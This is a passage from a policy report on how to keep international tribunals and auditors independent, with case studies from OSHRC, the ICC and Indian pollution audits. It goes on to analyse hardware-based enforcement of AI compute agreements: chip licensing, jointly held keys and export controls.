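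Posner and Yoo compared tribunals by how often states used and obeyed them, and found no sign that the independent ones did better. They treated the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights as special cases, because Europe was closer to a political union than the rest of the world.

Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter, also American law professors, replied the same year. They objected to setting aside the two European courts, which were among the busiest independent tribunals. They also argued that governments create independent courts to make their own promises believable, since a promise means little if the government that made it also judges whether it kept it. Governments keep some control because they can still choose judges, set budgets and rewrite treaties. Helfer and Slaughter call this "constrained independence".

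Compliance rates cannot show whether dependent or independent tribunals are more effective, because the two may hear different kinds of cases. Suppose there are 80 easy disputes and 20 hard ones, and losers obey 90 per cent of rulings in easy cases and 30 per cent in hard ones. A dependent tribunal that hears only cases both sides agree to submit may get just the easy ones. It then resolves 72 disputes, with a compliance rate of 90 per cent. An independent court that hears all 100 resolves more disputes, 78, but has a lower compliance rate of 78 per cent.

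A tribunal can also raise its compliance rate by never ordering anything the loser would refuse to do, so even a fully captured tribunal could have a perfect rate.

Posner and Yoo's argument works best when the two sides are equally powerful. If one side is dominant and provides most of the arbitrator's future work, the arbitrator has more reason to please it. Posner and Yoo's warning that governments may turn against independent courts has better support, since the southern African tribunal and the WTO's Appellate Body both lost their judges after unwelcome rulings. But in both cases a government caused this through appointments, one of the controls that Helfer and Slaughter expected to keep such courts acceptable.

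### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on money comes from pollution audits in India. Factories in the state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their emissions, much as the companies in the White House Accord will choose and pay theirs. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and published the results in 2013. They randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen half of the plants, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid those auditors more for accurate reports.

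Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the source of the fee. It also studied people who take measurements, and judges may respond differently.

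### A workplace safety regulator with a separate judge

Since the early 1970s, the United States has had one body inspect workplaces and another decide contested cases. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, writes safety standards, inspects workplaces, issues citations and proposes fines. A citation becomes final without a hearing unless the employer contests it within 15 working days. Contested cases go to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent body that can change or cancel the fine. Congress created the commission as a compromise after business groups objected to one department making the rules, enforcing them and judging disputes.

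The president appoints OSHRC's three members, with the Senate's consent, for staggered six-year terms. By law, the president can dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. An administrative law judge employed by OSHRC hears each case first. The judge's decision becomes final after 30 days unless one of the three members orders a review. Either side can then go to a federal appeals court.

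*Martin v. OSHRC* (1991) settled whose reading of a safety standard courts should follow when OSHA and OSHRC disagree. OSHA had cited a Colorado steel company because 28 workers exposed to coke-oven fumes had respirators that did not fit tightly enough. OSHRC cancelled the citation, holding that the cited standard did not cover respirator fit. The Supreme Court unanimously held that when a standard is ambiguous, courts must accept any reasonable reading by the Labor Secretary. It reasoned that the Secretary's department writes the standards and sees every inspection, while OSHRC sees only contested cases.

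OSHRC still decides the facts and can reject an unreasonable reading of a rule. In 2019, the Supreme Court limited this kind of deference to rules that remain genuinely ambiguous after a court has tried to interpret them. But under *Martin*, a separate judge protects an employer better from a false accusation than from a harsh interpretation of the rules.

The separation does even less to stop the government from sparing a guilty employer. In *Cuyahoga Valley Railway v. United Transportation Union* (1985), the Supreme Court held that OSHRC cannot stop the Secretary of Labor from withdrawing a citation, even if the workers' union objects. An administration that wants to protect a company can therefore drop the case before OSHRC rules on it.

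OSHRC needs two members to decide a case, and vacancies have repeatedly left it short since April 2023. One member's term ended that month, leaving one other member, whose term ended in April 2025. The Senate confirmed Jonathan Snare in October 2025, but he could not decide cases alone. By then, cases under review had been stuck for two and a half years. OSHRC still had a budget of about $15 million a year and its administrative law judges continued to hold hearings, so money was not the main obstacle.

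The effect of the vacancies depends on whether any members remain. A single member can order a review but cannot finish it. Until the review is finished, the employer has no final order to obey, and if it is contesting the citation in good faith, it usually does not have to fix the hazard. With no members, nobody can order a review, so new decisions by administrative law judges become final after 30 days. New decisions therefore take effect more reliably when the commission is empty than when it has one member, although older cases remain stuck in both situations.

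### Sanctions on judges from outside

A single long term does not protect judges from a government that has no part in appointing them. Judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences, are elected for a single nine-year term. The United States is not a member of the court, and in February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on its officials over its investigations of American forces in Afghanistan and of Israeli leaders.

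By the end of 2025, the United States had sanctioned eight of the court's 18 judges, along with the chief prosecutor and both deputy prosecutors. The sanctions freeze any assets they have in the United States and bar American companies from providing them services. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge under sanctions, told *Le Monde* that companies such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France.

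The American government sanctioned judges for particular decisions, which it could do because the ICC publishes who sat on each case and who dissented. On 15 December 2025, the court's appeals judges rejected an Israeli challenge to the investigation. Three days later, the United States sanctioned two judges from the majority. The earlier sanctions had not stopped them from ruling against Israel, but nobody can count the rulings that other judges may have softened or delayed in response.

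The court's earlier handling of Afghanistan gives more reason for concern. In April 2019, the United States revoked the prosecutor's visa, and a week later the judges refused to authorise the investigation, partly because they expected little cooperation from the governments involved. Appeals judges reversed that decision in 2020. In 2021, a new prosecutor gave priority to crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State over alleged crimes by American forces, citing limited resources. Both decisions had respectable reasons, so neither proves that the pressure worked, but a prosecutor can easily use a limited budget as a reason to avoid a fight with a powerful state.

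### Which protections the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest where researchers could compare the same judges under two sets of rules or assign auditors at random. The ratings below are judgments about the strength of the evidence for each protection, not about the protection's importance.

| Protection | Evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Judges serve one term, with no reappointment | Fairly strong | It comes from one reform at one court |
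| The parties do not choose or pay the fact-finder | Strong for auditors, weak for judges | The experiment changed several rules together |
| Judges do not sit in cases involving their own state | Strong that home bias exists, weaker that this cures it | Judges may also favour similar states |
| No party's own judge drafts the ruling | Moderate | The data end in 1994 and show a correlation |
| Judges stay until their successors arrive | Moderate | It rests on a few courts and commissions |
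| Individual votes remain secret | Mixed | Governments can infer a judge's views |
| Other governments shield judges from foreign sanctions | Weak | Few cases exist, and nobody has measured the effect on rulings |

Some of these protections can conflict. Letting judges stay until their successors arrive would have kept OSHRC working after April 2023. But a judge whose term has expired can lose the post as soon as the appointing government finds a replacement, so a long extension brings back the insecurity that a fixed term is meant to remove.

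## Sanctions carried out through AI chips under shared control

The EU can collect a fine without the offender's help by deducting it from money it pays the offender. Members of an AI agreement might have a similar power if chips ran only with a valid licence. They could then punish a breach by withholding or revoking the licence, without needing the government hosting the data centre to carry out the sanction.

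### How a finding would stop a chip

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include this idea in their plan for a worldwide "Pause Button" on AI training. They call it offline licensing, and it would work as follows:

1. A central authority, such as a national regulator or a treaty body, gives each chip a quota of operations or a licence for a limited time.
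2. The chip's hardware or firmware (its built-in software) counts the operations.
3. The operator requests a new licence before the old one runs out. It can arrive on a physical medium, so the data centre needs no internet connection.
4. The authority grants or refuses the renewal. Renewals could be automatic in normal times.
5. Without a new licence, the chip shuts down or becomes much slower.

A finding of breach gives the authority a reason to refuse at the fourth step. Other reasons could include the chip being moved to a prohibited country or linked to a prohibited user.

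The chip accepts a licence only if it carries the right digital signature, so whoever can sign licences controls which ones the chip accepts. Manufacturers usually approve the basic software that existing chips may load. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer that authority to a body the members choose, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance, but do not treat adjudication as a separate task. Their licensing authority would set the quotas, consider whether an operator had complied and refuse the renewal. The authority would therefore both judge breaches and punish them, unless the treaty required it to act on another body's findings.

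They also describe a narrower measure called model locking. Chips would encrypt a model during training, and its developer could not release it until an oversight body, or several parties jointly, supplied the key. Members could use this to block the release of one dangerous model without stopping a country's other computing, though the developer could still use the model internally.

### Smaller penalties for doubtful cases

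Members could also reduce a quota instead of cancelling it. Baker and colleagues do not discuss partial penalties for chips, but they recommend them in general when evidence is ambiguous. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely and intrusively. In an extreme case, they could demand that some or all of the suspect's computing clusters stop during the investigation. Members could also impose part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability, to deter a state from committing a series of breaches that are each too doubtful to punish.

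Suppose a state gains 10 from each doubtful breach and would lose 100 from a full shutdown. If the only choices are a full shutdown and nothing, cautious judges will choose nothing, and the state can keep repeating the breach. If they can cut its quota by 15 per cent, and the state loses 15 as a result, each breach leaves it 5 worse off. But an innocent state that produced the same suspicious evidence would also lose 15.

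### Hardware that applies the rule in advance

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious device, based on a concept by David Dalrymple. A tamper-proof enclosure would contain an AI chip and a second processor that checks how the chip is used and can enforce rules. The reason for this approach, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), is that there may be no organisation that every party would trust with detailed access to its AI programme. Anyone could audit the designs, and the device would reveal as little as possible about the work done on the chip.

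When the rule is a cap on training runs, the device could replace part of the adjudication. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a version in which each processor attaches a "receipt" to its results, stating how much computation went into them. The receipts for a finished model add up to the total since the start of its training. In the earlier example, State A's company trained one model in two stages, each below the cap. The receipts would count both stages together, and the hardware could stop the second when the total reached the cap. The members would have settled the legal question when they wrote the rule, and there would be no breach to judge.

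This works only for rules about things that hardware can measure. It also makes control over the rules more important, since members could update them after installation. A state that controlled the updates could lower the cap on a rival's chips without accusing it of a breach. Updates would therefore need the same joint approval as sanctions.

### What exists in 2026

No part of this system that is in use today allows several states to switch off a chip together.

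| Part | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reporting a chip's identity and location | In use on some Nvidia chips |
| Security features that prove what a chip ran | Limited versions exist, probably not secure enough against a determined state |
| Licences enforced by firmware | A design that could take under a year to develop, with weak protection against tampering |
| Tamper-proof enclosures that enforce rules | A design that needs years of research |
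| Keys held jointly by several states | A proposal |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about one type of enclosure. They thought engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But in September 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues still described such devices as unavailable. Scher and Thiergart also point out that physical inspections can often replace missing technology.

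The closest thing to a working system is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, generally available since May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the software only reads data from the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the tool for companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing power, known as "neoclouds". TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The article also says the tool will help American officials with inspections, but that Nvidia has not announced any penalties for refusing.

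American legislation also concentrates on finding chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials can check whether they have been diverted to a prohibited destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and counts "periodic on-site audits" as one acceptable mechanism, so a chip could comply without any new hardware.

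It is unclear whether the chip industry considers tracking feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a congressman's account that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could do the tracking.

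Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The Act would help the United States enforce its own export rules without giving other countries any say in how it does so.

### Nine keyholders and six signatures

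Suppose nine states hold one key each and any order to the chips needs six signatures. Any four states can then block the shutdown of an offender's chips by refusing to sign, because only five signatures remain, while a wrongful shutdown needs six states to sign.

Making licences expire unless six sign to renew them is another form of the default rule. It reverses the numbers, so any four can force a wrongful shutdown by refusing to sign, while six must sign to shield an offender.

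If *k* of *n* keyholders must sign an order, any *k* of them can approve it and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, which is ten in this case, so raising *k* makes it harder to approve an unjustified order but easier to block a justified one.

The risk comparison assumes that a dominant party captures each keyholder independently with probability 0.2, and that the rest always sign correctly. The last row adds a separate adjudicator, which the dominant party also captures with probability 0.2. In that row, licences renew automatically until the adjudicator finds a breach, then lapse unless six keyholders sign to keep them.

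| Rule | Needed for shielding | Needed for a wrongful shutdown | Probability of shielding | Probability of a wrongful shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six must sign to switch off | 4 keyholders | 6 keyholders | 0.086 | 0.003 |
| Six must sign to renew | 6 keyholders | 4 keyholders | 0.003 | 0.086 |
| Five must sign, under either rule | 5 keyholders | 5 keyholders | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Separate adjudicator; six can lift the sanction | Adjudicator or 6 keyholders | Adjudicator and 4 keyholders | 0.202 | 0.017 |

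With nine independent keyholders and no separate adjudicator, both risks are well below the 0.2 risk for a single body. One captured keyholder cannot decide the outcome alone, unlike a captured body in the earlier two-body example.

The advantage shrinks quickly if keyholders are allies, so the choice of keyholders matters more than their number. Suppose four of them depend on the dominant party, which has a 0.2 probability of capturing all four and otherwise captures none. If six must sign to switch off, the probability of shielding is about 0.21 and that of a wrongful shutdown is about 0.05. If six must sign to renew, the probability of a wrongful shutdown is 0.21 instead.

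Expiring licences also make absences dangerous, because a keyholder that fails to sign has the same effect as one that refuses. If a war or a change of government kept four keyholders from signing, every licensed chip in the world would eventually stop. That would punish everyone, whereas empty seats at the WTO left appeals undecided.

If a bloc of four refused to renew a rival's licences, the other five could retaliate by refusing to renew the bloc's. That threat might deter abuse, but it might also turn a dispute over one data centre into shutdowns on both sides.

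### Control over the supply of chips

Joint keys govern existing chips, but a state that controls the supply of new ones can punish a rival without using a key. Suppose the world's computing power doubles every year and State C, which has 10 per cent of it, can no longer buy or make new chips. After two years its share is 2.5 per cent, although all its licences are still valid.

The United States already uses its control over supply in this way. *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (Roll Call, January 2026) reported that the Trump administration would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, with 25 per cent going to the American government. The AI Overwatch Act, which is in the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act, would block sales of more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. Either policy can take effect without an international body finding that China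 broke a rule.

But the United States does not control the whole supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and that three companies make the high-speed memory. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could therefore restrain the United States in principle, but all three rely on it for their security. The Match Act, another measure in the defence bill, would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then apply American controls abroad.

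The companies that design the chips would also have an advantage over the other keyholders, because they would best understand the locking mechanisms. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers three ways to create a design that rivals could trust: checking an existing one, developing a new one together, or using redundant or adversarial designs. It also calls for oversight of production. If a chip ran only when an American and a Chinese component both approved, neither country would have to trust the other's component, but each would have a veto over every chip, which is also the main weakness of the two-member council in MIRI's draft treaty.

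Leaving the signature to the manufacturer would be simpler, but would probably give the manufacturer's government strong influence over the signature. In November 2026, Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, 11 days after he resigned. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump had lobbied the board directly.

### Older chips and seized chips

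Chips without a licensing mechanism would keep running after a sanction, and most of them are in the United States. Suppose that every new chip needs a licence from today and that the world's computing power again doubles every year. After three years, the older chips would provide an eighth of the total. If the United States still owned 72 per cent of them, it would have 9 per cent of the world's computing power outside the licensing system, nearly as large a share as China's total today. Shutting down all licensed American chips would therefore still leave the United States with a substantial AI programme.

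Members could replace the older chips, discarding millions of expensive processors, or attach external monitoring devices, though Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether these could cover every chip. Members could also move the older chips to monitored sites and, where the checks gave too little assurance, keep them switched off under continuous inspection. But inspectors need the host state's permission to stay, so the sanction would again depend on the state it was meant to punish.

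A host state could also seize licensed chips, including those that belong to foreign companies. If the enclosure worked as intended, the chips would permanently disable themselves when someone tampered with them, so the host would gain little. But the foreign owners would still lose their computing power, so a state with many foreign data centres could hurt other members.

If the host seized the buildings but left the enclosures alone, the chips would run until their licences ended. A site with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft in about three days, and a 30-day licence would allow ten times that many. A quota of operations would limit the damage better than an expiry date, but a small quota needs frequent renewal, which gives a hostile bloc more chances to refuse it.

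### A more valuable adjudicator

Automatic execution gives parties more reason to capture the adjudicator. Nigeria has carried out about 16 per cent of the ECOWAS Court's judgments against it. At that rate, a false finding that would do a rival 100 units of damage if carried out does only 16 on average. If chips carry out every finding, it does the full 100, so a dominant party could justify spending about six times as much to obtain one. An offender would have equally strong reasons to prevent an honest finding.

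The last row of the keyholder table has the same problem. Almost all of the 0.202 probability of shielding comes from the adjudicator, because keyholders can lift a sanction but cannot impose one without a finding. If the keyholders also approved every finding without examining it, the probability of a wrongful shutdown would rise to 0.2, as it did with two bodies.

Judges might also become more cautious without being pressured, as the IAEA's Board probably did in the South Korean case. An adjudicator whose ruling would stop a country's data centres within days would have a much stronger reason to call the evidence insufficient. The adjudicator could rule more freely if a finding at first only reduced the country's quota, with a full shutdown after an appeal. The accused state could then keep most of its computing power while it appealed, which would protect a wrongly accused state but also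 let a guilty one keep training.

Baker and colleagues describe an alternative that removes the power to punish from the licensing system. A few of a country's own chips would grant its licences, and the other members would monitor all communication with those chips. They would see every licence but could not refuse one. A captured adjudicator could then do much less harm, but an honest one would again need governments to act on its findings.
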